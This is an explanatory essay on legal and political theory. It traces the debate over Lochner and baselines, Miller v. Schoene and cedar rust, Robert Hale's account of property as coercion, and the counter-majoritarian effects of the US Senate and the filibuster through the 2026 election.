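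He objected that the common law is itself law, made by judges and enforced by officials. A hotel can offer $12 a week because the law gives it control of the building and lets it turn away anyone who refuses its terms. The economist Robert Hale had made this argument in the 1920s. A state without a minimum wage has therefore still chosen a rule, and Rae had argued much the same about leaving any law as it is.

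Sunstein read *West Coast Hotel* as the moment when the Court recognised that the market was not neutral. Hughes could call low wages a subsidy to employers only if the Court no longer treated the common-law bargain as the neutral starting point. Sunstein believed that the Court still treated existing arrangements as neutral in other cases, such as *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which struck down limits on campaign spending and took the existing distribution of wealth as given.

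Sunstein's argument is only that a state can't defend leaving wages to the market by claiming that it has made no choice. This doesn't prove that a minimum wage is a good idea, and a state may have excellent reasons to leave wages to the market, such as protecting jobs.

### What the other cases show

In *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (2003), Bernstein argued that three historical claims in Sunstein's article were wrong: that the justices had thought of the common law as part of nature, that they had tried to protect the existing distribution of wealth, and that the Court had abandoned *Lochner* because it realized it had been using government inaction as its baseline.

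His evidence comes largely from cases that receive less attention. In a later exchange on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, he noted that Sunstein's article had cited fewer than a dozen cases. The Court of that period did not strike down inheritance taxes or widows' pensions. It upheld laws that made employers pay wages in cash and laws that limited working hours in mines and, in some industries, for men generally. It also consistently upheld workers' compensation, which replaced a central common-law rule by requiring employers to pay for injuries even when they were not at fault. Judges would have been unlikely to allow that change if they had thought the common law was natural and untouchable.

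The text of *West Coast Hotel* partly supports Bernstein's third objection. Sunstein gave the paragraph about subsidies more weight than Hughes did. It comes late in the opinion, as an additional reason, after Hughes has already rejected *Adkins* on the grounds of unequal bargaining power and respect for the legislature.

In his reply, *Lochnering* (2003), Sunstein agreed that his article "was not a work of legal history" and called Bernstein's article an extremely valuable addition. But he thought Bernstein had not properly explained how the Court understood the police power. The justices said they would allow laws that served the general welfare, but they did not count strengthening the weaker side of a bargain as serving it. Sunstein saw a close link between that exclusion and their use of common-law baselines.

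In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"De-habilitating" Lochner*, the constitutional scholar Akhil Amar argued that the Court allowed laws that protected workers' health and safety but condemned laws that openly favoured labour over capital, as Peckham's dismissal of a pure "labor law" and Pitney's defence of unequal fortunes both show. Amar also pointed out that the Constitution itself had redistributed property on a huge scale when the Thirteenth Amendment freed enslaved people without compensating slaveholders.

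Bernstein answered by citing *Holden*, in which the Court had accepted unequal bargaining power as a reason to limit miners' hours. But he conceded that the Court had struck down one type of law that might be called redistributive, the type it believed had no purpose except to help unions. On his reading, the justices thought unions were monopolies and potentially oppressive, and that a general presumption of free contract served workers better.

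The full set of cases refutes the idea that the Court froze the distribution of wealth, but not a narrower version of Sunstein's thesis. When a law dealt directly with adults' wages, or with their power to bargain for better ones, the majorities in *Adkins* and *Coppage* explicitly took the existing bargain as the baseline. They only had to presume that the common law should prevail, not believe that it was natural.

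### Activism, class legislation or the wrong right

Lawyers of almost every political persuasion came to regard *Lochner* as a mistake, but they disagree about why. *The Return of Lochner* (Colby and Smith, 2015) traces how their explanations changed. For decades, most conservatives have said that judges should not have enforced a right that the Constitution does not mention. Liberals said something similar until the Court began to protect other unlisted rights, such as access to contraception. They now tend to say that the Court in *Lochner* chose the wrong right to protect.

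The charge of judicial activism reflects Holmes's dissent better than it reflects the views of the other justices. As Keith Whittington observes in *The Troublesome Case of Lochner*, only Holmes thought that the justices should not evaluate laws like the one limiting bakers' hours at all. Harlan also reviewed that law, but upheld it because he gave more weight to the legislature's judgement. The charge does identify a real fault in Peckham's opinion, which puts a judge's impression of the baking trade above the legislature's. But it applies to any decision that strikes down a law on debatable grounds, and it doesn't explain why the Court upheld so many labour laws while striking down others.

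Case records complicate the moral question of whether liberty of contract was the wrong right to protect, but they cannot settle it. In *Lochner and Liberty*, the legal scholar Jedediah Purdy gives the example of *Buchanan v. Warley* (1917), in which the Court used a white seller's economic liberty to strike down a law that segregated housing by race. Purdy accepts that the old story of judges simply imposing free-market policy was too crude, but he still thinks the popularity of free-market ideas helped shape what the Court found persuasive.

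A third explanation is that the Court was enforcing an old rule against *class legislation*, meaning laws that benefit one group at another's expense without serving the public. This explanation has the best support in *Lochner* itself. According to the casebook introduction, the New York judges split over whether the hours limit was a health measure or class legislation, and Peckham's opinion follows the same division. The rule also explains why he tolerated the sanitary rules, which protected people who ate the bread.

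But a rule against class legislation needs a baseline. In *Coppage*, Pitney objected that the Kansas law took liberty from employers to the advantage of workers and their unions. He did not ask whether the rules that let a railway dismiss union members gave employers a similar advantage. The class-legislation account explains what the Court was looking for, and Sunstein's explains why it found favouritism in the new statute but not in the law it replaced. Together they fit *Coppage* and *Adkins* better than the activism charge or the wrong-right charge. *Lochner* is a weaker example for Sunstein, because the majority might have upheld the limit if it had believed the medical evidence.

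Liberals and conservatives have since used *Lochner* as an accusation against each other. According to Bernstein's history, Justice Stephen Breyer, a liberal, raised the case in 2001 when the majority used free speech to limit economic regulation. Justice Antonin Scalia, a conservative, raised it two years later when the majority struck down a ban on gay sex. Both were accusing colleagues of judicial activism for overriding legislatures, which is a different criticism from Sunstein's.

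The activism charge implies that judges should stand aside. The Court did so for minimum wages in *West Coast Hotel*, and Parrish won her case because her state had already passed a law. In 1923, according to the *Adkins* majority, three times as many states had declined to pass such a law as had adopted one. A chambermaid in a state that still had none in 1937 gained only the possibility of one, and her employer could go on paying whatever she would accept until the legislature acted.

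## Apple trees, cedar trees and Robert Hale's argument about property

Nine years before *West Coast Hotel*, the Supreme Court said that a state makes a choice when it leaves a conflict alone. The case concerned cedar rust, a fungus that alternates between red cedars and apple trees. It does the cedars little harm, but it blotches and shrinks apples and can eventually kill the apple trees. It cannot spread from one apple tree to another, so cutting down the cedars around an orchard stops it. Virginia passed a law for this purpose in 1914, and a 1920 amendment set the distance from the orchard at two miles.

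Casper Miller, a doctor, lived with his mother and sister near New Market, where about 200 cedars lined their driveway. The state entomologist ordered the family to cut them down, and the Millers argued that this took their property without due process. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), all nine justices rejected that argument. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone wrote that the state had to choose between apple and cedar trees wherever they stood dangerously close together. Doing nothing and letting the orchards suffer would have been "none the less a choice". The legislature could therefore save the trees it thought more valuable to the public. The Millers received $100 towards the cost of removal and nothing for the cedars.

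Before 1914, Virginians could keep cedar trees even if the trees harmed a neighbour's orchard. Stone argued that this was also a rule, and that it favoured cedar owners. In *The Law and Economics of Cedar-Apple Rust*, the economist William Fischel (2004) reports finding a note in the margin of Stone's draft from Justice James McReynolds, who had voted with the majority in *Adkins*. McReynolds wrote that inaction is not always equivalent to action and asked Stone to explain. Stone left the wording unchanged, and McReynolds still voted with him.

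McReynolds had a point, because a legislature that doesn't know why apples are dying has not chosen to let them die. Scientists didn't work out the fungus's life cycle until 1888, so although the law favoured cedar owners in both 1880 and 1913, that could be called a decision only in 1913.

### How Virginia cut its cedars

The cutting was gentler in practice than the opinion suggests. Fischel went through the records of the state's horticultural society, whose members were mostly apple growers and whose directors had drafted the bill. The growers paid for the work through a tax on their own orchards. The law applied only where a county or district adopted it, and even there ten landowners had to request an inspection first. Most growers asked their neighbours and sent their own workers to cut the trees. One plant pathologist estimated that ten times as many cedars were cut without an official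 order as with one in Frederick County between 1915 and 1918.

Many owners were glad to be rid of the cedars, which spread over abandoned fields and had to be cleared before a farmer could plough again. The growers also left the logs, which made good fence posts.

Compensation caused more trouble. The 1914 act let courts award damages without limiting what the damages were for, and owners soon noticed. One farmer who had let the growers take his cedars for nothing regretted it when a neighbour collected $25 for trees of no particular value. The money came out of the orchard tax, so in 1922 the society resolved to oppose such payments. Four years later Virginia's highest court read the act as covering only costs such as disrupted farm work. That excluded the Millers' loss, which they put at $5,000 to $7,000 when the average American family earned about $2,300 a year. Fischel thinks that trees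 like theirs, planted to improve a home, were exactly what the act's drafters had meant to pay for. Miller may have thought so too, having voted for the law in 1914 as a member of the state's House of Delegates, where it passed 88 to 0.

Fischel still defends the result, because telling real affection for cedars from pretense would have cost too much. But he disputes the lesson that scholars have drawn from the case, that the law had no neutral standard for preferring apples. Similar fungi had forced people to choose between wheat and barberry bushes, and between white pines and currants, and people nearly everywhere had saved the plant with the higher commercial value. On the Great Plains, where cedars sheltered farms from the wind, people sometimes cut down the apple trees instead. In Fischel's phrase, "prices made rights", and Virginia was never likely to sacrifice its apple industry.

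Fischel's evidence shows that the choice was easy to predict, not that there was no choice. He also concedes that his rule is slightly circular, because prices normally depend on who has which rights. He answers that apples and cedars had acquired their prices under the same rules, before anyone knew about the rust, so the prices were a fair outside measure. That is a good answer for trees, but it would not help with wages, where the price itself is in dispute and the law has already helped to set it.

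West Virginia passed a similar law in 1925. Cutting cedars did little good in the village of Shepherdstown, because Maryland's cedars stood uncut across the river. In 1929 the state senate unanimously passed an amendment that would have required a quarter of all landowners, rather than just ten landowners, to ask for the cutting. Apple growers had it held up in a committee of the lower house, where it died. When the axemen came for a neighbour's trees, a local artist named Serena Dandridge tied American flags to the branches and clung to the largest remaining cedar until somebody pulled her off. Blocking the amendment protected the apple growers because the cutting law was now the status quo, whereas blocking the original bill would have protected the cedars.

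### From the right to exclude to the wage

Stone had earlier been dean of Columbia's law school. Samuels (1973), in *The Economy as a System of Power and Its Legal Bases*, records that Stone invited the economist Robert Hale to teach there in 1919. Five years before the cedar decision, Hale had published the argument that Sunstein later took up, and he went on to use the case as a leading example of it.

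Hale (1923) made the argument in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, a review of a book by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver. Carver wanted the government to prevent violence and fraud, enforce contracts, run a few services such as lighthouses, and otherwise mostly leave the economy alone. He believed that such a system would involve very little compulsion. Hale replied that it would involve a great deal.

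1. An owner can keep everyone else from using a thing. The law backs the owner even against people who would use it peacefully, so it does more than keep the peace.
2. The owner can lift this ban for anyone, on terms of the owner's choosing. For a bag of peanuts, the terms may be five cents.
3. A person without property has to eat. No law forbids eating, but somebody owns all the food in the community, and the law forbids taking it.
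4. This person cannot grow food without land or make goods to sell without equipment, and other people own those too.
5. The remaining way to get money is to work for an owner. A worker who refuses one employer must accept another's terms or go hungry.
6. Employers need something as well. Workers can withhold their labour, a power that Hale thought the law had neither created nor destroyed, and the more their absence would hurt, the more they can ask.
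7. The wage is therefore what the employer pays to stop the worker from leaving, and the work is what the worker gives to get past the employer's legal right to withhold money. The terms depend on how badly each would do without the other.

Steps 3 to 5 are the easiest to challenge because they assume that the worker has no family, charity, public relief or common land to turn to. Where such help exists, the threat of hunger is weaker. But Hale could reply that public relief and common land are legal arrangements too.

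The philosopher Morris Cohen (1927) compared owners to governments in *Property and Sovereignty*. He argued that property is a relation between people rather than between a person and a thing, and that its essence is the right to exclude. If my neighbour needs what I own, the law gives me a limited but real power to make him do what I want. Property law also helps decide who will get goods that do not exist yet. When a court rules that a gas company is entitled to a 6 percent return, it assigns the company a share of future production, which Cohen likened to a power to tax.

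The legal scholar Thomas Merrill, in *Property and Sovereignty, Information and Audience*, accepts that private property and political authority are alternative ways of governing. He rejects the idea that more of one means less of the other, because owners who want strong rights against strangers need a good deal of help from the state. This corrects Cohen but supports the first step of Hale's argument.

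### Changing a wage without regulating it

Suppose a worker and the owner of a workshop together produce goods worth 100 a week. If they cannot agree, the worker can earn 10 from odd jobs and the owner can make 40 by running the machines alone. Working together adds 50. If they split this gain equally, each receives 25 on top of what they could get alone, so the worker gets 35 and the owner 65.

The legislature then opens some common land on which the worker could earn 30. Working together now adds only 30 to what the two could earn separately. Each gets half of that on top of what they could earn alone, so the worker receives 45 and the owner 55. Nobody has regulated the wage, the two still produce 100, and the worker may never use the land. In this example, each extra unit that the worker could earn alone raises the wage by half a unit.

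| What the worker could get alone | What the owner could get alone | Gain from working together | Worker receives | Owner receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 50 | 35 | 65 |
| 30 | 40 | 30 | 45 | 55 |
| 10 | 20 | 70 | 45 | 55 |
| 70 | 40 | none | 70, working alone | 40, working alone |

A law can have the same effect by weakening the owner's alternative, as in the third row, where a tax on idle machines might cut it from 40 to 20. The fourth row shows the limit, because the two would do better apart if the worker could get 70 alone. That might be fine if the 70 came from productive land, but if it came from a public benefit, the community would lose 60 of output and taxpayers would have to fund the 70.

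The equal split is an assumption, and competition would change it. If dozens of workers with the same poor alternative wanted the one job, the wage would fall to about 10, and opening the land would then raise it by the full 20. If dozens of owners wanted the one worker, they would bid the wage up to about 60, and opening the land would make no difference. Legal fallbacks matter most to workers who have few employers to choose from. In *Stakes of Law or Hale and Foucault*, the legal scholar Duncan Kennedy draws a general lesson from Hale, that legal rules give groups unequal strength when they bargain over what they have produced together.

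Suppose opening the land requires the consent of both the worker and the owner. The owner would lose 10 and so would refuse. In the factory example, side payments could sometimes win consent to a change because cleaning the air created a gain to share. Here the total is 100 either way, so the worker cannot compensate the owner without giving up the whole gain. If the land had already been open and the owner proposed to close it, the worker would refuse for the same reason, and the wage would stay at 45.

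### Is refusing to deal a kind of force?

The legal scholar Richard Epstein is Hale's best-known modern critic. In *The Assault that Failed* (1999), a review of a book about Hale, Epstein counted himself among the defenders of laissez-faire and ranked Hale as one of its most formidable opponents. Cato Unbound's *Justifying (Some) Coercion* (2007) sets out the distinction central to his defence, which is that coercion means threatening force to get something, while refusing to deal with a person who will not do what you want is a different kind of threat. A definition of coercion that includes such refusals makes virtually all market behaviour coercive.

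Most people recognise this distinction. A robber threatens to take what the victim already has, while an employer who withdraws a job offer leaves the applicant as he was. In an article opposing the legal scholar Hanoch Dagan's case for unions, Epstein added that a rule against force is practical because it applies to everybody, whatever the distribution of wealth, imposes simple duties, and works in both small and large societies. He also argued that employers have to attend to their workers' needs to recruit and keep them. How far they have to do so depends on competition, as the workshop example suggests.

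Hale had tried to answer this objection in advance. He imagined a driver who says "Pay me a thousand dollars" to a pedestrian and promises in return to take care not to hit them. Strictly, the driver is offering to help by braking or steering away, but nearly everyone would call it a threat because drivers already have a duty to avoid pedestrians. Whether withholding something counts as a threat therefore depends on what people already owe each other.

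The same difficulty arises with the hungry worker. An employer who refuses to hire him uses no force, but if the worker quietly takes bread from the employer's kitchen, the police will use force against him. Epstein's side can reasonably call this force defensive, since the bread belongs to the employer. But to answer Hale, they need a reason beyond the law itself for why the bread belongs to the employer.

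Natural-rights theorists offer one. The English philosopher John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that people come to own unclaimed things by working on them, even before any government exists. An older theory gives ownership to whoever occupies a thing first. On either view the state recognises property but does not create it, so a legislature is not free to hand it out as it likes. Fischel notes that the legal scholar Eric Claeys regards *Miller v. Schoene* as a regrettable step in the Court's abandonment of natural rights. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein, who follows Kant, objects to treating property as a form of government at all. In *Property and Sovereignty: How to Tell the Difference*, he accepts that owners and governments both tell others what to do, but argues that they have authority over different things.

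Cohen thought the occupation theory had fatal flaws. He argued that few great fortunes were simply found, and that discovering a river hardly entitles someone to all its water. Even if the first occupant has a good claim, he added, the claim need not last for ever or pass to heirs. Defenders can reply that an owner may give away or sell whatever he rightly owns. But then each owner's title depends on how the property was acquired and passed on, and much of the world's land changed hands through conquest. A natural-rights theory can strongly protect an owner whose property was justly acquired and transferred, but it gives no general protection to the existing distribution, which is what a veto protects.

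It also leaves much of Hale's argument intact. Even if the workshop owner has a perfect natural right to the machines, a change in the law on common land would raise the wage from 35 to 45 without touching them.

### Kidneys and company towns

Matt Zwolinski, a philosopher with libertarian sympathies, raised a different problem. If property is coercive because the state helps owners exclude others, then the right to control one's own body is coercive too. A person who refuses to donate a kidney would be coercing the dying patient who needs it.

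Hale could have accepted this with little difficulty, because he thought that workers used coercion when they obtained high wages by threatening to leave, and he insisted that calling an act coercive does not condemn it. Samuels also read the word as neutral in Hale's work, but warned that hardly anyone can use it without emotion. The kidney example is a stronger objection to people who quote Hale as if calling something coercive settled whether it was wrong. Zwolinski finds such people among both progressive legal scholars and conservatives such as Sohrab Ahmari.

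Zwolinski's *Are Markets Coercive?* (*Politics, Philosophy & Economics*, 2026) criticises both Hale and the libertarians. Libertarians who define voluntary exchange as free of coercion build their moral conclusion into the definition. They then struggle to explain why a competitive market is better than a monopoly, since neither involves force. If coercion is everywhere, as Hale argues, the word cannot be used to distinguish the arrangements that deserve criticism.

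Zwolinski proposes to separate the description from the judgement. Property restricts people's options with the backing of the state, and he is willing to call that coercion. How much it matters is a question of degree, which depends on whether people have alternatives, whether vital interests are at stake and how widely power is spread. A company town, where one firm dominates the jobs, does badly on this test. A competitive market with a decent safety net often does well. (One reader objected that the article's definition leaves out the ordinary bandit, who coerces people with no institution behind him.)

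This test is more useful than either position it replaces because it turns an argument about a word into questions people can investigate. It also makes the defence of markets depend partly on law, since a safety net is a legal arrangement. People who accept the test can still disagree about how generous the safety net should be.

### Made by law, and justified or not

Hale argued that incomes depend on law, but he did not think this proved them unjustified. Whether an owner has done anything useful, he wrote, affects whether the income is justified, not whether collecting it involved coercion.

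He did think that the first claim changed what needed justifying, and he used a streetcar to illustrate this. The conductor hands one passenger $4.95 and another five cents, which looks like gross favouritism until you learn that the first paid with a five-dollar bill and the second with a dime. Hale applied the comparison to incomes that do nothing to encourage production. Taxing $9,990,000 from a person with $10 million, and nothing from a person with $10,000, seems monstrous if you look only at what each pays. But if the law gave them those incomes, Hale thought, the unequal tax is more like the conductor's unequal change. A natural-rights theorist would reject the comparison, because on that view the money never belonged to the government.

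Hale then listed reasons for leaving some inequalities alone. High rewards can encourage people to produce what others need. Sudden changes can cause serious hardship, and someone who paid the full price for an asset seems to have a better claim to keep it than someone who paid nothing. Cohen made a similar argument about land that a family's ancestor had stolen in the days of William the Conqueror. If the family has since held the land in good faith, he argued, taking it away would make everyone less secure, and a morality that ignored the hardship would be a poor one.

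A person can accept all of these reasons and still acknowledge that law helped create the existing distribution. But Hale noticed that the law of his day protected settled expectations unevenly. A worker who had spent years learning a trade could lose as much when it disappeared as an investor whose shares became worthless, but the law did not treat the worker's expectations as property.

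## The US Senate: equal votes for unequal states

Each state has two senators, so Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, has as many as California, with more than 39 million. Under the Constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its own consent. Landowners have weaker protection, since the government may take land for a road if it pays a fair price. No bill becomes law unless the Senate passes it, so equal representation helps determine who can stop a change.

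### Holding out in Philadelphia

Delegates from twelve of the thirteen states met in Philadelphia in 1787 to repair the national government. Under the Articles of Confederation, the constitution then in force, each state had one vote in Congress. Virginia's delegates proposed a legislature with two chambers, both with seats in proportion to population. New Jersey's delegates answered with a plan that kept one vote per state, which Delaware had instructed its delegates not to give up. Gunning Bedford of Delaware warned that if the large states dissolved the confederation, the small ones would find a foreign ally. The convention voted five states to four, with Massachusetts evenly split, for seats by population in the House and equal votes for the states in the Senate.

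Alexander Hamilton told the convention that the dispute was "a contest for power, not for liberty", since people in small states would be no less free than people in large ones. McGowan (2004), in *American Democracy*, describes the small states as classic hold-outs. The other delegates wanted a constitution that every state would ratify, and the small states demanded equal votes in the Senate as "rent" for their consent.

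The reversion point helps to explain why the small states could demand equal votes in the Senate. If the convention had failed, the Articles would have stayed in force, and the large states would have been left with a Congress that could not levy taxes and in which Delaware had the same vote as Virginia. The large states were in a similar position to Oregon's voters, who accepted large school budgets because the fallback was unacceptable to them. The small states also needed a stronger government, so their threat may have been partly a bluff, but the large states did not test it.

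### Sixty-seven to one

California has 66.8 times as many people as Wyoming, according to the July 2025 estimates released with the Census Bureau's *Press Kit*. The gap between the largest and smallest states was much smaller in 1790. *Senate Countermajoritarianism* (Evans 2024) cites census populations from that year of 821,287 for Virginia, which then included Kentucky, and 59,096 for Delaware, a ratio of about 14 to one.

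The 26 smallest states hold 17.5 percent of the fifty states' population and elect 52 senators, enough to pass a bill by simple majority. In 1790, the smallest states that could form a Senate majority held 27 percent of the population. Blocking a bill with a filibuster takes 41 senators, and the 21 smallest states, with 11.2 percent of the population, elect 42. The nine largest states hold 51.2 percent of the population and elect 18 senators.

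These shares are the lowest that arithmetic allows. They would describe real votes only if the small states voted together, which they rarely do.

### Dahl's comparison

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued against equal state representation in *How Democratic Is the American Constitution?* (2001). He started from the principle that a government should give equal weight to the good of every person its decisions bind, and concluded that citizens' votes should count equally. He thought democracy required more than majority rule, because a majority could use its power to stop a minority from voting. He also accepted that unequal representation could be legitimate if it protected a genuine interest from attack by a democratic majority.

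Dahl compared the 22 longest-standing democracies and found that the United States had the most unequal representation and stood out even among the federations. *Senate Democracy* (Orts, 2019) cites Dahl's figures showing that one citizen's vote never counts for more than 21 times another's in the upper chambers of countries such as Australia, Canada, Germany and India. Orts also cites a wider comparison by the political scientist Arend Lijphart, in which only Argentina's legislature was more unequal than the American one.

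Dahl concluded that small states did not meet his test for an exception. He argued that their people had never needed special protection from laws passed by Congress, and had little in common except living in a state with few people. For example, the two least populous states today are Wyoming, whose senators are both Republicans, and Vermont, whose senators both caucus with the Democrats. McGowan agrees, and adds that even a shared interest would not justify extra votes without a reason why that interest deserved them.

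Dahl's case is stronger on fairness than on results. As McGowan points out, all 22 countries Dahl compared were stable, so Dahl could not say which kind of constitution makes a democracy more stable. He also could not show that one design solves problems better than another. For someone who doesn't share his view of political equality, the comparison offers little evidence that equal state representation has made Americans worse governed.

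### Sixty votes to end a debate

The Constitution requires only a simple majority to pass an ordinary bill in the Senate. The 60-vote hurdle comes from the *filibuster*, the practice of blocking a bill by refusing to let debate end. *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) traces the filibuster to an 1806 rule change that removed the procedure for closing debate by majority vote. In 1917 senators created a way to end debate, called *cloture*, which at first took two-thirds of those voting. Southern senators used the filibuster against civil-rights bills for decades, and in 1975 the Senate lowered the threshold to three-fifths of its members, normally 60. Senators once had to keep talking to hold up a bill, but now one senator can object, and the bill stalls unless 60 senators vote to proceed.

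Suppose the hundred senators stand in a line from left to right. Under simple majority rule, a bill that moves policy to the left needs the support of the 51st senator from the left. With the filibuster, it needs the 60th. A bill that moves policy to the right then needs the 60th from the right, who is the 41st from the left. The gridlock interval therefore runs from the 41st senator to the 60th, and any policy between them stays where it is.

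Some decisions are exempt from the 60-vote rule. Democrats ended it for most presidential nominees in 2013, and Republicans did the same for Supreme Court nominees in 2017. Certain bills on taxes and spending can pass with a simple majority under a procedure called *reconciliation*. These exceptions affect who gains from the rule. A party that mainly wants to change taxes and appoint judges can achieve much of its agenda with 51 votes, while a party that wants new regulation usually needs 60.

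The filibuster has been an obstacle for both parties in 2026. President Trump spent much of the year pressing Republican senators to abolish it so that they could pass the SAVE America Act, but their leader, John Thune, repeatedly answered that he did not have the votes. Democrats then won 56 seats in the November election. On 1 December they kept Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to end the filibuster. Schumer has not said whether he would end it. A bipartisan plan from Senators Jeff Merkley and Steve Daines, which needs 67 votes, would keep the 60-vote threshold but let bipartisan bills pass by simple majority. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) explains that the new majority could override the rules without Republican help, but that Democrats disagree about whether they should.

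Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) warns that even the most sweeping change might achieve little before 2029, because Trump can veto what Congress passes. A bill with the 67 Senate votes needed to override him already has the 60 needed to beat a filibuster, so Tsebelis would call the filibuster absorbed on bills that Trump opposes. It still matters for bills that he would sign but that 41 senators want to stop.

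The filibuster and equal state representation depart from majority rule in different ways. The filibuster, like other supermajority rules, fails May's neutrality condition, while equal representation fails his anonymity condition because a vote's weight depends on where the voter lives. Residents of small states get extra power whether they want to block a change or make one.

The filibuster and the equal representation of states can work against each other. Evans examined cloture votes from 1917 to 2022 and found 570 that failed even though most of the senators voting wanted to end debate. In 153 of them, or 27 percent, the senators who blocked the bill or nomination represented most of the country's population. In the other 73 percent, they represented a minority of it.

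### Money, votes and judges

Equal representation gives anyone gathering votes for a spending bill a reason to start with small states. An extra $100 per resident costs about $59 million in Wyoming and $3.9 billion in California, but each state has two votes. The political scientists Frances Lee and Bruce Oppenheimer studied the consequences of equal representation in *Sizing Up the Senate* (1999). Evans cites related work by Lee as part of the compelling evidence that small states use their votes to get more federal money than their populations alone would bring.

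The coronavirus relief law of March 2020, for example, guaranteed every state at least $1.25 billion from one fund, which came to about $2,160 per person in Wyoming. Dividing the $139 billion set aside for the states evenly would have given each person about $420. The Senate doesn't explain the whole gap, because small states have some fixed costs to spread over fewer people, but those costs would hardly justify a gap that large.

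To measure the effect on policy, Johnson and Miller, in *The Conservative Policy Bias of US Senate Malapportionment*, recalculated the results of 804 votes that the news publisher Congressional Quarterly had selected as the key votes of each year between 1961 and 2019. They weighted each senator's vote as if the Senate still had 100 seats but gave one to each state and divided the other 50 by population. Pennsylvania would have had four seats in 2009, for example, so each of its two senators counted as two votes, while a senator from a state entitled to one seat counted as half a vote.

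Reweighting changed the result of 138 votes, or 17 percent. In 76 of these, the real Senate approved something the reweighted Senate would have rejected, and in the other 62 it did the reverse. Equal representation therefore helped proposals pass at least as often as it blocked them.

Most of the changes favoured the Democrats. Johnson and Miller knew the president's position in 94 of the 138 cases, and in 78 of those the reweighted result was better for the Democratic side. But under Lyndon Johnson and Jimmy Carter, both Democrats, seven of the eleven changes would have gone against the president. All seven changes under Barack Obama would have helped him, and twelve of the thirteen under Trump would have hurt him. Reweighting would also have overturned George H. W. Bush's veto of the Civil Rights Act of 1990, which survived by a single vote in the Senate.

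These figures come from reweighting the votes of senators who actually served. In a Senate with seats allocated differently, parties would have chosen other candidates and leaders would have brought other bills to the floor. Key votes are also closer and more controversial than most. The direction of the bias is therefore more believable than the exact count. The imagined Senate still favored small states, which makes the estimate cautious in that respect.

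Evans used a simpler method on every recorded Senate vote from 1789 to 2022. He credited each senator with half their state's population and counted the votes in which the side with more senators represented fewer people. This happened in just under 12 percent of votes overall. The rate was about 2 percent in 2013–14, under a Democratic majority, and nearly 40 percent in 2017–18, under a Republican one.

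Such results were more common when votes were close and when the majority party represented a smaller share of the population. How unevenly people were spread among the states made no detectable difference on its own. How often the Senate overrides most of the population depends on which states each party wins, so the rise from 14-to-1 to 67-to-1 is a poor guide to it.

Orts calculates that senators representing a minority of Americans have confirmed several Supreme Court justices. The Senate confirmed Brett Kavanaugh by 50 votes to 48 in 2018, and the 50 senators represented 44 percent of the population. The share was 42 percent for Neil Gorsuch, confirmed by 54 to 45 in 2017. In an earlier draft, Orts gives 48 percent for Clarence Thomas and 49 percent for Samuel Alito. To confirm Gorsuch, Republicans had to abolish the filibuster for Supreme Court nominees. Had they kept it, senators representing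 most Americans could have blocked him. Justices serve for life, so each of these votes can affect the law long after the Senate's majority has changed.

### From New Jersey to Wyoming

Of today's 21 smallest states, only Delaware, Rhode Island and New Hampshire were among the thirteen that made the bargain. New Jersey's delegates led the resistance to Virginia's plan and demanded equal votes. New Jersey is now the eleventh-largest state, with about 670,000 more people than Virginia, so equal votes leave its residents worse off.

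Most of the states that gain today joined later, and politicians often had the Senate in mind when they decided which territories to admit. According to Evans, Congress generally admitted free and slave states together before the Civil War to preserve the South's veto over abolition. Slaveholders gained from a rule that the small states had won for other reasons. As late as the 1950s, the decision to admit Alaska and Hawaii depended on which party seemed likely to win their Senate seats.

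The link between small states and the Republican Party is more recent. Most Americans still lived in rural areas in 1900, but by 2020 only about 14 percent did, and rural voters had moved towards the Republicans. In seven Congresses between 1995 and 2022, the Senate majority represented less than half of the population, and each time it was Republican. In *Wither the Senate?*, Drutman (2024) dates the Republican advantage back about four decades. He argues that Republicans had many ways to win a majority of seats without representing most Americans, while Democrats had none.

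The election of November 2026 tested how much that advantage protects. Republicans held 53 seats before it and Democrats held 47. Democrats gained nine seats. *Midterms map shows Senate before and after* (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026) lists gains in Maine, Ohio, Iowa, Kansas, North Carolina, South Carolina and Texas. Mississippi followed, according to *2026 Election Update* (Scott, 2026), and Alaska was the ninth. According to *The New Shape of the Senate* (Kondik, 2026), from January 2027 Democrats will hold 18 seats in states that Trump won in 2024, while Republicans will hold none in states that he lost.

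The table groups the states by their 2025 populations and counts independents with the party they sit with.

| States | Share of population | Senators before the election | Senators from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 smallest | 2.9% | 11 Republicans, 9 Democrats | 9 Republicans, 11 Democrats |
| 21 smallest | 11.2% | 27 Republicans, 15 Democrats | 22 Republicans, 20 Democrats |
| 26 smallest | 17.5% | 33 Republicans, 19 Democrats | 28 Republicans, 24 Democrats |
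| 9 largest | 51.2% | 9 Republicans, 9 Democrats | 6 Republicans, 12 Democrats |

Republicans owed their old majority to the smaller half of the states, where they led by 14 seats. They still lead there, but only by four seats, and Democrats now have a majority in the ten smallest states. Small-state voters have a permanent advantage in the Senate, but a party benefits from it only while it wins those states.

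Whether the new Senate still favours Republicans depends on the measure. A spreadsheet titled *Senate Popular Vote and Proportion of Population Represented by Party 1990-2026* shows the 56 Democrats representing 63.9 percent of the population and the 44 Republicans representing 36.1 percent, so Democrats have fewer seats than their share of the population would suggest. But it also shows that Democrats won 51.5 percent of the votes cast over the three elections that filled the chamber, so they have more seats than their share of the vote would suggest. The measures differ because the population figure counts everyone in a state as represented by its senator, even one who won narrowly. In the outgoing Senate, Republicans held 53 seats after winning slightly fewer votes than the Democrats.

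The filibuster gives the losing party considerable power even after such a defeat. Any 41 of the 44 Republicans can block a bill, and the 41 from the smallest states represent about a quarter of the population. That is more than twice the theoretical minimum of 11.2 percent but still far below half.

### What the defenders say

Many defenders of equal representation appeal to federalism. The United States is a union of states that keep their own powers, and a chamber in which each has the same voice stops the most populous ones from running the union by themselves, as the Virginians seemed about to do in 1787. Orts, who wants to change the rule, accepts that the European Union and the United Nations face a similar problem in balancing territories against populations. Dahl's answer was that other federations manage with much less inequality, so federalism may justify some extra weight for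 small states but not 67 to one. McGowan adds that senators no longer speak for state governments, because the Seventeenth Amendment of 1913 transferred their selection from state legislatures to voters.

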